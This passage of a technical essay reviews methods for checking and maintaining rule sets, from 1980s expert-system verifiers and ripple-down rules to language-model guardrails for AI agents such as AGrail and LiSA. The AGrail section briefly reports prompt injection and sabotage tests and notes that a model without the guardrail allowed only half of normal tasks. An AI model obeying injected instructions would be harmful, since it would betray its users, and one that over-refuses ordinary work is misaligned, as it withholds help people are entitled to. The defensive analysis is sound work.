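- B: if the assessment of mental state is irrelevant, there is no problem with mental state.
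- C: if the patient is lucid, there is no problem with mental state.

Rule C is redundant, because A and B together already lead from "lucid" to "no problem". Comparing the rules in pairs doesn't reveal this, because A has a different conclusion from the other two. B and C have the same conclusion but unrelated conditions, so neither is a narrower version of the other.

KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, found such faults by tracing every conclusion back to the inputs that could produce it. Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, showed that this method can in principle find every contradiction and redundancy in a rule set without variables. For each conclusion the program computes a label, which lists the smallest sets of inputs that lead to it. It starts with the rules that depend only on inputs and then moves on to rules that depend on those. With the DISPLAN rules it would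 proceed as follows:

1. A depends only on an input, so the label of "irrelevant" is {lucid}.
2. C also depends only on an input, so the label of "no problem" is {lucid}.
3. B depends on "irrelevant". Replacing "irrelevant" with its label gives {lucid}, which is already in the label of "no problem".

The program then looks for rules that contribute nothing unique to any label. A is the only source of the label for "irrelevant", so it stays. B and C both contribute {lucid} to "no problem", so the program reports both. Only one of them can be deleted, and a person has to choose which. In DISPLAN, C was clearly the one to delete because the real rule B covered every kind of assessment, not only mental state.

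Labels also reveal conflicts. Suppose an expert has declared that nobody can be both a student and a member of staff. If the label of "student" is {member of the university, enrolled} and the label of "staff" is {member of the university, teaches}, the program combines them and checks whether one person could meet all three conditions. A doctoral student who teaches could, so the program reports a possible contradiction. The declaration itself may be wrong here, since some people are both.

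EVA, a later Lockheed project, tested rules for redundancy with a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. It removed a rule, assumed that the rule's conditions were true, and tried to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. Applied to DISPLAN, this test correctly identifies C as redundant, because "lucid" still leads to "no problem" through A and B. B has to stay because "irrelevant" on its own leads to no conclusion without it. EVA could also translate rules from several commercial products into one internal language.

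COVER, which Preece's group built at Concordia University in Montreal, also searched for gaps across chains of rules. The table below compares the five programs.

| | Redundancy | Conflict | Loops | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCOCIN checker | pairs of rules | pairs of rules | no | all combinations within a group |
| CHECK | pairs of rules | pairs with identical conditions | yes | unused values only |
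| KB-Reducer | chains | chains | yes, but must be removed before other checks | no |
| EVA | chains | chains | yes | unused values only |
| COVER | chains | chains | yes | likely combinations, across chains |

### What the checks cost

Checking for dead ends and unused conclusions takes little computation. The program looks up each condition and conclusion only once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of rules. This check would find R4, as long as someone keeps the list of tools up to date.

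Comparing every pair in a set of n rules takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For a set as large as XCON's 6,200 rules, that is about 19.2 million. A modern computer can easily do this, and the full comparison is seldom necessary. When a rule is added, a program only has to compare it with the existing 6,200. VEPA, a recent guardrail system, checks each new rule for contradictions before the rule takes effect.

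A full search for gaps takes far more computation, because p fields that can each take m values have m to the power p combinations. (The 1992 survey prints this as p to the power m, but its worked examples use the correct form.) The cytoxan rules had three fields with two values each, so they had 8 combinations. Twenty yes/no fields have 1,048,576, and each additional yes/no field doubles the number.

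ONCOCIN kept its tables small by grouping the rules, but grouping doesn't always help. Preece and colleagues had two rule sets, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules set the same field. A guardrail is a more extreme case because all its rules decide the same thing, whether to allow or refuse. Its builders would have to group the rules in some other way, perhaps by the tool the agent is trying to use.

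COVER used two shortcuts to reduce the search. It tried only combinations of fields that already appeared together in a rule or a chain, and it started with the smallest. If a small combination had no rule, it skipped the larger ones that contained it. It would have reported C4 and C8 as one gap, "low counts and not the first cycle after radiation". One set of 162 rules used 16 fields with six values each, which makes about 2.8 trillion combinations, but COVER generated only 168,000.

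Because of the first shortcut, COVER may miss a gap that depends on two fields if no rule has linked them. This is a serious weakness for a guardrail, because new kinds of incident often involve a combination that nobody had thought about.

Tracing chains can take the longest, and the number of rules poorly predicts the time needed. KB-Reducer needed 10 hours of computing time for 570 rules. Boeing later extended it to handle equations. According to Williamson and Dahl's *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations*, the extended version checked one set of 123 rules in just over five minutes but took about 120 hours on another of 156. On most of Boeing's rule sets, the program got stuck before it reached the error analysis, so the engineers stopped it and checked the rules it had already processed, usually about two-thirds of the set.

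The number of rules leading to each conclusion matters, but the length of the chains matters most. Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five real systems and never came near the worst case, because the chains were short. They suspected that this was typical. It should also be true of many guardrails, since their rules usually go straight from a proposed action to a decision.

### What the tools found in finished systems

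The developers of those five systems had tested them to their own satisfaction and delivered them, but COVER still found anomalies. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* gives the counts for four of them. The sizes include frames and similar structures as well as rules.

| System | Purpose | Size | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | diagnosing faults in a NASA astronaut's jetpack | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
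| TAPES | recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | planning health care | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | diagnosing faults for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The systems had 118 anomalies in total. The largest system had fewer than two per hundred items and DISPLAN had about sixteen, so size alone doesn't explain the counts. DISPLAN was the only system to make much use of variables, which let one rule cover many cases but give its author more ways to make mistakes. Its 40 conflicts may also come from fewer than 40 mistakes, because one contradictory pair can produce a separate report for every chain that leads to it.

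The counts also depend on the tool. Lockheed's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991) describes a successor to EVA that checked the same jetpack system, which had 104 rules by then. The successor found 4 redundant rules, 9 unreachable terms and "many" rules that could never fire.

One of the jetpack's faulty rules was supposed to detect a failure in the control electronics. It required the automatic attitude hold to be off while its gyro was on, which was impossible, so the rule could never fire. Its author had meant to write "on" instead of "off". Anyone reading the list of rules would have thought the system could detect this failure.

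The redundant rule in DISPLAN was left over from an unfinished change. The developers had added the idea of an irrelevant assessment and written general rules for it, but had not removed the older rule that did the same thing for mental state.

One conflict in DISPLAN was caused by an entry in a list. One rule set the answer to "going home" to "no" for a homeless patient. Another marked every item on the list of home assessments as irrelevant for such a patient. "Going home" was on that list, so the system concluded both "no" and "irrelevant" for the same question. Keeping changeable facts in lists makes a rule set easier to update, as XCON's component database did, but a new list entry can create a conflict even if nobody edits a rule. A guardrail that keeps its approved recipients in a list would need to check its rules again whenever the list changes.

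Preece and Shinghal found that the anomalies frequently pointed to real errors, with three main exceptions. Some loops were deliberate. Some gaps were cases in which the system was supposed to do nothing. Some redundant rules were harmless because the system tried specific rules before general ones. DMS1, for example, had a rule for three warning lamps and a narrower one for the same three lamps plus a fourth. This worked because the narrower rule came first in the file. But the rules contained no indication that the order mattered, so anyone who rearranged the file could have broken the system. The developers could have added "and the fourth lamp is off" to the broader rule, but decided not to because it would have made the rules more complicated.

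Preece and Shinghal judged the quickest checks to be the most useful for the time they take. These checks look for dead ends and unused conclusions, which usually mean that something is wrong. Preece helped to build COVER, so this was not an independent assessment, but the developers did correct the errors COVER found.

### Errors that leave the logic intact

If someone had typed 2,500 instead of 250 in rule 80, the cytoxan table would have had the same conflict, redundancy and two gaps, because the rule would still have applied to C1 and contradicted nothing. A doctor reading the table might have noticed the tenfold overdose, but the checker had no information about safe doses.

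The table also has columns only for fields that some rule already uses. If the right dose depended on kidney function and no rule mentioned it, the checker would not have reported a gap. Similarly, no check of the email agent's rules would reveal that they do not cover calendar invitations.

Several research groups have tried to measure how many errors such tools miss by planting faults in a rule set and counting how many are found. In a University of Minnesota study of 41 rules for chip manufacturing, a simple checker that compared rules in pairs found between 19% and 38% of the faults, depending on the stage of development at which the researchers introduced them. Test cases based on what the system was supposed to do found between 62% and 92%. Preece points out that this comparison favours testing, because the checker was of the most basic kind and the system was small enough to test exhaustively,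 which is rarely possible in industry.

Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* describes an experiment in which developers and specialists looked for planted faults in two expert systems for nuclear power. The groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as those who only read the rules, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. Those who used an improved version of COVER found 59% of the faults. No group in the experiment ran test cases.

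A study at the University of Savoie combined both approaches on a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults. The researchers planted faults in three versions of the system and ran three tools on each: one that checked for redundancy and conflict, one that checked for gaps, and one that generated test cases. In every version, each tool found at least 27% of the planted faults, and the three together found at least 61%. Fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, so using only two of the tools would have missed many of them. Preece acknowledges that three versions of one system are too few for firm percentages.

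## GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules: correcting a rule by adding an exception

The ONCOCIN checker and its successors looked for faults in rules that people had already written. In Sydney, Paul Compton and his colleagues changed how people add rules. While maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research that interpreted thyroid tests, they had found over the years that a small correction could make other conclusions wrong. They devised ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert who disagrees with a conclusion attaches an exception to the rule that produced it. Nobody edits or deletes existing rules. Although this is an add-only loop, medical laboratories have used it for years on rule sets larger than XCON's.

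### What went wrong in GARVAN-ES1

GARVAN-ES1 added comments to thyroid test reports to help family doctors understand the results. It went into routine use in 1984. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, cites a count that put it among the first four medical expert systems to do so. Its builders kept adding rules while it was in use. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. The team could add only about two rules a day.

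In *Knowledge maintenance*, Menzies (1999) cites Compton's report of a system that always needed one more essential change, and concludes that a rule set may never stop needing changes, even if its subject is stable.

The rule file *Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989) shows why changing a rule was risky. It has the same field names and diagnosis numbers as GARVAN-ES1, so it is almost certainly a version of that system's rules. Two of its rules determine whether a patient's thyroid hormones count as low, and more than 20 others depend on the result. Anyone who widened the definition of "low" to correct one patient's report could have changed the comments for patients with different conditions.

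The file also has plenty of clutter. Two rules have the same number, conditions and comment. Five rules carry the note "possibly wrong see ken". One condition requires a test result to be both missing and normal. This is impossible but harmless, because another rule covers the case the author evidently meant. The rule that searches doctors' notes for signs of an overactive thyroid looks for "graves" (Graves' disease is a common cause) and the misspellings "guaves" and "gaves", presumably because someone added each misspelling after the program missed it.

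Compton and Jansen traced the maintenance problems to the way experts explain themselves. Experts at the Garvan Institute looked at a case, gave a conclusion and, if asked, pointed to a few features that supported it. They were justifying the conclusion rather than reporting how they had reached it, and their justification varied with the context. In Richards's example, croaking is a good reason to call an animal a frog if the alternative is a leopard, but not if the alternative is a toad. A programmer who turns "it croaks" into a general rule for frogs leaves out the alternative that made it a good reason.

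Reports about an agent's mistakes are often justifications of this kind. An employee who complains that salary details "went to a free-mail address" is explaining what was wrong with that email, not proposing a rule for all email. R5, which blocks one free-mail provider entirely, came from reading such a complaint as a rule.

### How an exception works

Ripple-down rules keep each justification in its context. A correction takes five steps:

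1. An expert decides that the program's conclusion is wrong and gives the right one.
2. The program finds the rule responsible and shows the stored case that led someone to add that rule, which Compton and Jansen call its cornerstone case.
3. The program lists the differences between the stored case and the new one.
4. The expert picks one or more differences that justify the new conclusion, and these become the conditions of a new rule.
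5. The program attaches the new rule to the old one as an exception and stores the new case with it.

If the two cases have no differences, the expert has to get more data, add a new field that separates them, or accept that the program can't tell them apart.

Gaines and Compton give an example from a reconstruction of GARVAN-ES1. Two of the readings, T3 and FTI, indicate how much thyroid hormone is in the blood, and TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid to make more. Each rule is numbered by the case that prompted it and the diagnosis it gives, so rule 2.32 came from case 2 and gives diagnosis 32 to patients with low T3 and low FTI. In the 1989 file, diagnosis 32 is the "sick euthyroid state", in which another illness lowers the readings although the thyroid is healthy.

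| Case | T3 and FTI | TSH | Sick | Hypothyroidism mentioned | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low | normal | yes | no | 32 |
| 25 | low | high | no | no | 11 |
| 41 | low | high | yes | no | 15 |
| 79 | low | missing | yes | yes | 14 |

Case 25 has low T3 and FTI, so rule 2.32 gives it diagnosis 32, but the right diagnosis is 11. The program shows case 2 for comparison. The expert picks case 25's high TSH as the difference, and rule 25.11 becomes an exception to rule 2.32.

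Case 41 also has a high TSH, so the new rule gives it diagnosis 11, but it should get 15. This time the program shows case 25. Unlike the patient in case 25, the patient in case 41 is sick, is not of ovulatory age and has a borderline high TSH. The expert picks "sick", and rule 41.15 becomes an exception to the exception.

Case 79 has no TSH result. Rule 25.11 doesn't apply, so the program falls back on rule 2.32 and gives diagnosis 32 instead of the correct one, 14. The program shows case 2 again. For the new rule, 79.14, the expert picks the missing TSH, the mention of hypothyroidism and "sick", although both patients are sick. The program tries rule 79.14 only if 25.11 doesn't apply.

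The rules now look like this:

- 2.32: if T3 and FTI are low, diagnosis 32
  - 25.11: except if TSH is high, diagnosis 11
    - 41.15: except if the patient is also sick, diagnosis 15
  - 79.14: failing that, except if TSH is missing, hypothyroidism is mentioned and the patient is sick, diagnosis 14

All the earlier cases keep their diagnoses. Case 2 has a normal TSH, so neither 25.11 nor 79.14 applies to it. Case 25 is not sick, so 41.15 doesn't apply. Case 41 meets the conditions of 25.11, so the program never tries 79.14. The program doesn't try any of the exceptions for patients whose T3 or FTI is not low.

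Editing the original rule would have been riskier. Requiring a normal TSH in rule 2.32 would have corrected the misdiagnosis of case 25, but the rule would no longer have applied to any patient without a TSH result. Unless another rule applied, the program would have given those patients its default diagnosis, "no thyroid disorder".

The protection covers only stored cases. Suppose the program had once correctly given diagnosis 11 to a sick patient with a high TSH, and nobody had stored the case because it needed no correction. Rule 41.15 would change that diagnosis to 15, and the expert would get no warning.

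Experts also add rules only when real cases go wrong, so they don't look for gaps in advance. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* defends this because practical systems cover a huge number of possible data patterns, most of which may never occur. This argument is reasonable for blood tests but weaker for a guardrail, because attackers look for such patterns.

### Several conclusions for one case

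The original method gives each case a single conclusion, which is awkward when a blood sample shows both a thyroid problem and high cholesterol. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* (Kang, Preston and Compton) describes a version that can give several. The program tries every top-level rule, then the exceptions to each rule that applied, and so on down. The last rule that applies on each path gives a conclusion.

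The expert can now correct the program in two ways. When the program misses a conclusion, the expert adds a rule for it. When the program gives a wrong conclusion that nothing should replace, the expert adds a stopping rule, which is an exception with no conclusion of its own.

A new top-level rule could affect many stored cases, so the program has to show the expert more than one. In Richards's animal example, suppose an expert adds a top-level rule for a toad that croaks and has black spots. The program first shows the stored frog, and the expert picks black spots as the difference. The stored leopard also has black spots, so the program shows it next, and the expert adds croaking as a second condition. The finished rule, "croaks and has black spots", covers neither the frog nor the leopard. The old frog rule still applies to the toad, so that rule needs a stopping rule for croaking animals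 with black spots.

A guardrail that only allows or refuses could use the original method, but one that also reports which kinds of risk it found would need the version that can give several conclusions.

### Use in hospitals and laboratories

PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, wrote comments on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, gives its history. A trainee pathologist built about 200 rules before launch and expanded the set to about 2,000. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. Kang and colleagues say PEIRS needed a programmer only to set up the data fields at the start.

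The hospital stopped using PEIRS because its new information system couldn't send cases to PEIRS and receive comments back, not because of the rules themselves. A guardrail could fail in the same way if a new version of an agent stopped passing it the fields its rules depend on.

Members of the PEIRS group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the version with several conclusions to laboratories. The company's software logged all activity at one large pathology practice for 29 months. According to *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of University of New South Wales course slides, the software interpreted 6,302,456 cases in that time, and pathologists added 16,558 rules in 353 hours of work. That is 77 seconds per rule and about 12 hours a month. The rules were spread across 20 separate rule sets. The slides put the error rate at 0.2% with a question mark, and the doubt is justified if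 the figure comes from corrections, since pathologists could correct only the errors they noticed.

*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) reports on later logs, which covered longer periods. Experts kept adding rules for years and could add one very quickly, however large or old the rule set was. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The largest set in use has about 16,000 rules, more than twice as many as XCON had in 1987.

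These figures are the best evidence that a rule set can keep growing without becoming harder to change, but they leave out some of the work. A pathologist has already noticed the error and the feature that explains it before starting to add a rule, so the log covers only the time spent on the last step. At DEC, by contrast, an engineer had to investigate every complaint about XCON. The evidence also comes largely from people with a stake in the method, and Compton owns a small share of the company.

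### Tests with simulated experts

Kang and colleagues replaced the expert with a program to test what would have happened with a less capable expert or with the same cases in a different order, which laboratory logs can't show. They used three sets of cases with known answers: chess endgames, tic-tac-toe positions and GARVAN-ES1's thyroid cases. For each set, a machine-learning program called Induct built a rule set from all the cases. That rule set then served as the expert, supplying the right conclusion and choosing conditions from the list of differences.

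The researchers varied how well the simulated expert chose conditions. The best used every relevant condition from Induct's rules, the middling ones used only one, and the worst picked a difference at random. Each expert built a rule set from scratch nine times, with the cases in a different random order each time. The researchers tested the rule sets on the 25% of cases they had held back.

Every expert except the random one produced rules about as accurate as those Induct learned directly, although Induct did slightly better after many cases. Errors on cases already seen stayed well below those on new cases, but were not zero because the program stores only some of the cases it sees.

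The comparisons took little effort. Kang and colleagues put every new rule at the top level, where it could affect the most stored cases. Even so, the competent experts had to look at only two to six cases per rule on average. The random expert had to look at as many as 19 for one thyroid rule.

### Repeated rules and the order of cases

The main objection to ripple-down rules is that experts may have to enter the same knowledge many times, because an exception applies only under the rule it belongs to. Suppose an email guardrail has one rule that blocks sending confidential data to outsiders and another, in a separate branch, that blocks large attachments. After a complaint, someone adds an exception for the company's auditor to the confidentiality rule. The attachment rule still blocks large files sent to the auditor until a second complaint prompts someone to add the same exception there.

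The order in which cases arrive also affects how many rules are needed. In Richards's animal example, the version with several conclusions needs an extra rule only because the leopard came before the toad. The expert had defined leopards by their black spots and then had to add an exception for a spotted toad. If the toad had come first, the expert would have chosen a better definition of a leopard.

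Exceptions can make a rule set shorter. Gaines and Compton show this with a small problem about prescribing contact lenses, which ordinarily needs nine rules with 25 conditions. With "no lenses" as the default and exceptions to it, five rules with eight conditions give the same answers.

Gaines and Compton also compare rule sets for the thyroid data. An expert using ripple-down rules and two machine-learning programs each worked from 8,000 cases, and researchers tested the results on another 1,514:

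| Author of the rules | Number of rules | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, ripple-down rules | 550 | 2.8% |
| ID3, ordinary rules | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct, ripple-down rules | 195 | 2.31% |

The expert's rules were about as accurate as ID3's and hardly more numerous. They were also fewer than GARVAN-ES1's original 650, and the rate of adding them rose from two a day to ten an hour. Some of that gain may have come from rebuilding a system whose subject was already familiar, as with XCON's rewrites. But Induct produced a much smaller set of 174 rules from all 9,514 cases, which shows that the expert's set contained repetition. The gap in conditions is narrower, 731 for the expert against 478 for Induct, because the expert usually added the fewest conditions that would separate two cases.

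Induct could write fewer rules because it analysed all the cases together, while the expert responded to one error at a time. Gaines and Compton therefore suggest running Induct occasionally on a mature system to compress the rules. Doing so requires a large set of cases with known answers, which a guardrail may not have. Induct also can't add a field that is missing from the data, whereas the experts at St Vincent's often added fields as they wrote rules.

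The version with several conclusions reduces the problem. Kang and colleagues found that it generally needed fewer corrections than the original and that its results varied less with the order of cases. They attribute this to putting new rules at the top level, where the rules apply to every case.

Repetition is a minor problem for a pathology laboratory, since adding another copy of a rule takes a minute or two. It is a bigger problem in a guardrail, because people may discover each missing copy only after another leak or another blocked email.

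### Stored cases also go out of date

Gaines and Compton also had a larger set of 43,472 thyroid cases, dating from late 1979 to early 1990, which included the 9,514. They divided it by date into eight equal blocks, used Induct to generate rules from each block, and tested each set of rules on the other seven blocks. This is one of the few direct measurements of how quickly fixed rules become outdated.

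The rules from the first block got 4.3% of the second block wrong, 6.8% of the third, 10.4% of the fourth and 14.1% of the fifth. Rules from the fifth block stayed accurate longer, getting about 4% wrong on each of the next three blocks. The biggest disruption came in 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures as work on the expert system began.

Rules from the last block did even worse on older cases, getting 26% of the second block wrong. Some of this error may reflect a different mix of patients, but it suggests that the right answer for a stored case can change. Ripple-down rules would then preserve an outdated conclusion, because each new exception has to leave the stored case's conclusion unchanged unless the expert decides otherwise. In the email example, the decision on a stored email to the former auditor would still be treated as correct. Someone would have to review the stored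 cases as well as the rules whenever company policy changed.

### When a language model makes the correction

Ripple-down rules depend on a competent judge, who has to notice the error, know the right conclusion and choose a difference that matters. The program checks only that the difference is real and that the new rule does not affect the relevant stored cases. When the expert compared cases 41 and 25, "not of ovulatory age" would have passed these checks as readily as "sick".

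A language model could easily fill in the form by reading the report, comparing the two cases and picking a difference. Limiting the model to real differences would prevent some bad rules, and the stored cases would block some regressions. For example, if the guardrail had stored a harmless email to a customer at the free-mail provider, the program would have rejected R5 as too broad. Without that stored email, R5 would have passed, because the provider's name is a real difference between the leaked email and most others.

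In Kang and colleagues' tests, the random expert produced less accurate rules than the others even though it always had the right conclusion, which suggests what poor choices would do. A language model working from user reports would sometimes have the wrong conclusion, since some reports are mistaken. If it accepted a false report, the program would store that case as a cornerstone and require later rules to respect it.

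The data would also need more preparation. A program can list the differences between two thyroid reports because both have the same fields. To compare two emails this way, a model would first have to turn each into fields, as in VEPA, with the same risk of parsing errors.

The people writing the rules seem to have contributed knowledge of the subject as well as the right answers. IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with statistical methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All the methods did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole of India. *Industrial Applications* suggests this was because the rule writers understood what an address should look like. Whether a language model could understand an organisation's private policies in the same way would depend on how much it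 had been told about them.

Ripple-down rules have already been used around another system, as they would be in a guardrail. *Paul Compton's home page* describes projects in which an existing program's conclusion stands unless a ripple-down rule overrides it. One corrected a program that looked for duplicate invoices, and another improved a machine-learning model of credit risk that had too few training examples. A guardrail could similarly have a language model propose the distinguishing feature and a person confirm both the feature and the right decision. At the pathologists' pace of 77 seconds per rule, one person could confirm about 45 corrections an hour.

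## AGrail and LiSA: guardrails that keep their rules in plain language

With ripple-down rules, an expert chooses the feature that separates a new case from an old one. AGrail and LiSA leave that choice to software, mostly language models, and write their rules as sentences instead of conditions on fixed fields. ONCOCIN's tables and later checkers need rules written as conditions on fixed fields, so they don't work on these.

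Both systems merge and drop rules as well as add them. AGrail edits its rules after every action it inspects, while LiSA collects reports of mistakes and reworks its rules in batches.

### How AGrail checks an action and updates its memory

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) calls its rules safety checks. Each check has a name, a short definition and a category. The default categories are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An operator can add categories and set principles for the agent, for example that a user without a driving licence cannot rent a car.

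Suppose an agent is about to move a file to a folder that already contains a file of the same name. The command looks harmless, but it would destroy the older file. AGrail takes five steps:

1. Retrieve: a small model rewrites the action in general terms, without the particular file names. AGrail finds the most similar action in its memory and fetches the checks stored with it.
2. Propose: a model called the Analyzer compares those checks with the action. It can add missing checks, correct or merge existing ones, or write a new list if the stored action is too different.
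3. Test: a second copy of the model, the Executor, goes through the list. It deletes any check it considers wrong, duplicate, unnecessary or likely to block a legitimate action. It settles the rest by reasoning or with a tool, such as a program that looks for an existing file at the destination.
4. Decide: if any check finds a danger, AGrail blocks the action.
5. Store: the remaining checks go into memory. They overwrite the old entry if the Analyzer judged that it matched or if the two actions are more than 0.8 similar.

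None of these steps uses user reports. The models alone judge which checks are good, so a mistaken deletion can go uncorrected.

The Executor also judges each check against a single action, but its deletions affect all similar actions. If the agent moves a file into an empty folder, the Executor might delete the check for overwriting as unnecessary. The next agent to move a file would then get a list without that check, unless the Analyzer generated it again. The Analyzer's instructions tell it to judge the stored list by general standards, but the Executor's do not.

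### Does AGrail's memory settle?

Luo and colleagues tested this by filling AGrail's memory with irrelevant and redundant checks, giving it the same action repeatedly, and measuring how close its list of checks came to the correct one. The list stabilised near the correct one after the fourth repetition, sooner for an action that needed one check than for one that needed two. Three runs with different starting memories ended with lists that were over 98% similar in wording.

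They repeated the second test on a hospital database, where the runs were over 95% similar by the fifth repetition. The right answer there was too complex to write as a single check, so this result shows that the runs agreed with each other but not that they were correct.

AGrail can therefore clean up a cluttered list for one action. In real use, thousands of different actions would arrive in an unpredictable order, and each could overwrite the entry for a similar one. Three other experiments are closer to those conditions.

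AGrail shuffled a set of web tasks into three random orders. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy averaged 99.1% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Order mattered much more with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 72.8% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

The second measured how much the memory helped. Claude's accuracy on familiar kinds of web task was 95.6% with no memory, 96.5% with a memory frozen after training and 99.1% with one that kept updating. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 67.9%, 70.9% and 74.1%. (The paper's main table has 84.1% for the last figure, but the precision and recall in its appendix fit 74.1%.)

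In the third test, AGrail carried its memory from the web tasks to the hospital database. Claude still got everything right. GPT-4o also got everything right when it started afresh, but with the old memory its accuracy fell to 94% and it caught only 89% of the violations. Checks learned for one job can evidently reduce accuracy on another.

AGrail did well on Safe-OS, a set of 100 tasks that its team built for agents operating a computer. Running on Claude, it allowed 95.6% of normal tasks and stopped every prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It let through 3.8% of sabotage attempts and 5% of actions that were dangerous only because of what was already on the disk. Without AGrail, the same Claude model allowed only half of the normal tasks when asked to judge their safety. The models tested date from 2024, and the stronger ones were already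 less sensitive to order and to leftover checks.

### How LiSA turns reported mistakes into rules

LiSA adds a memory to an ordinary guardrail, which is a small language model that allows or refuses actions. The model never changes. Users report its mistakes, and LiSA builds two kinds of rules from the reports.

A larger model writes the broad rules. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, it read each day's reports together and wrote up to three rules. It was told to leave out names and details of particular cases. One rule lets people in confidential roles share general or public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclose no protected data.

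A broad rule goes wrong where similar cases have different right answers, so LiSA also writes local rules. It converts every reported case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups cases whose embeddings are close. If a group contains both cases to allow and cases to refuse, LiSA uses a fixed template to write a pair of opposite rules that list the differences between the two sets of cases.

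One published pair of rules conflicts over whether it is appropriate to tell others that a man called Ben attended a public lecture. The first difference listed is that the acceptable cases involved public lectures and interfaith dialogue, while the others involved fringe groups with radical beliefs. The second is that Emily expressed concern, while Sarah shared her growing fears. The first is a plausible boundary, but the second is an accident of wording that would make the rule brittle.

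Local rules resemble ripple-down exceptions because they record what separates two cases with opposite answers. But no expert picks the difference, and a local rule isn't attached to the broad rule it limits.

Kim and colleagues give a mathematical reason for writing local rules only for mixed groups, where refusal is right in some cases and wrong in others. If refusal is right in a fraction η of a group's cases, a single decision for the whole group must be wrong in at least the smaller of η and 1 − η. If the group makes up a share p of all cases, local rules can therefore reduce the overall error rate by at most p × min(η, 1 − η). This limit is zero when every case in the group has the same right answer. For a group that is 10% of all cases, with refusal right in 30% of them, the limit is 3 percentage points.

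For each new case, LiSA gives the guardrail up to five similar past cases, two local rules and two broad rules. The guardrail decides whether to apply, skip or override each one or treat it as uncertain, and then judges the case. If LiSA finds no usable rule, the guardrail judges the case without memory. These limits keep the prompt short however large the memory grows, which avoids the problems of long rule lists. However, a relevant rule that ranks third among the local or broad rules is left out and has no effect.

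### The confidence gate

A broad rule based on one or two reports may be wrong, so LiSA withholds it until it has enough evidence. Let s be the number of cases that support the rule and c the number that contradict it. The rule's reliability, θ, is the unknown share of cases in which its recommendation is right. LiSA starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s supporting and c contradicting cases, θ has the probability distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c), and LiSA calculates:

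confidence = Q_δ(Beta(1 + s, 1 + c))

Q_δ is the lower δ quantile, the value that θ falls below with probability δ. LiSA uses the rule only if this confidence reaches a set threshold.

With no contradictions, the probability that θ is below x is x^(s+1), so the confidence is δ^(1/(s+1)). At the 10% quantile (δ = 0.1), one supporting case gives a confidence of √0.1, or about 0.32. Ten cases give 0.1^(1/11), or about 0.81, and twenty give about 0.90. Simple accuracy, s/(s + c), would be 1.0 in all three cases.

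| Supporting cases, no contradictions | Confidence at the 10% quantile | Confidence at the 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.55 (0.549) |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Kim and colleagues used the 5% quantile and a threshold of 0.55. With no contradictions, a rule needs five supporting cases to pass, and four fall just short. With one contradiction it needs seven, and with five contradictions about fifteen. If the counted cases fairly represent future ones, a rule that passes has at most a 5% chance of being right less than 55% of the time.

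A new rule's counts may not represent the evidence for it well, because they start from all of that day's reports, not only those about the rule's subject. Suppose users report eight mistakes in a day, and in seven of them the guardrail should have allowed the action. Any rule written that day to allow something starts with seven supporting cases and one contradiction, and passes immediately, even if only one of the seven was related to it.

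LiSA also adds up the counts of supporting cases when it merges rules. If it merges two rules from the same day, it counts the same reports twice, which is the problem Suwa and colleagues described in expert systems that add up scores. One of LiSA's published rules had 170 supporting cases. The longest simulation had only 500 cases, and users reported only the mistakes, so some reports were probably counted more than once.

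VEPA uses a similar gate for executable rules, where a program can tell exactly which past cases each rule covers.

Local rules don't pass through the gate. Two similar reports with opposite answers are enough to create a pair, even if one of the reports is false.

The gate is also slow to remove a stale rule, because old cases count as much as new ones. By the formula, it takes nine contradictions to stop the use of a rule with 20 supporting cases, and it would take more than 100 for the rule with 170. If a company changed its auditor, a well-supported rule allowing mail to the old one could stay in use despite many complaints. Local rules might help sooner, since the first complaint could create a mixed group with the older reports.

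### Why LiSA rebuilds its rules

LiSA could simply add each day's rules to the old ones and merge any that are similar. The result would then depend on which rule came first. Take three rules for an email agent:

- A: do not send salary details to private addresses.
- B: do not send staff records to private addresses.
- C: do not send staff records outside the company.

Suppose the distance between the embeddings of rules A and B is 0.14, between B and C 0.16, and between A and C 0.30. An appending system discards a new rule if its distance from any rule it already has is below 0.20. If the rules arrive in the order A, B, C, the system discards B and keeps A and C. If B arrives first, the system discards both A and C. Without C, staff records could go to another company's business address.

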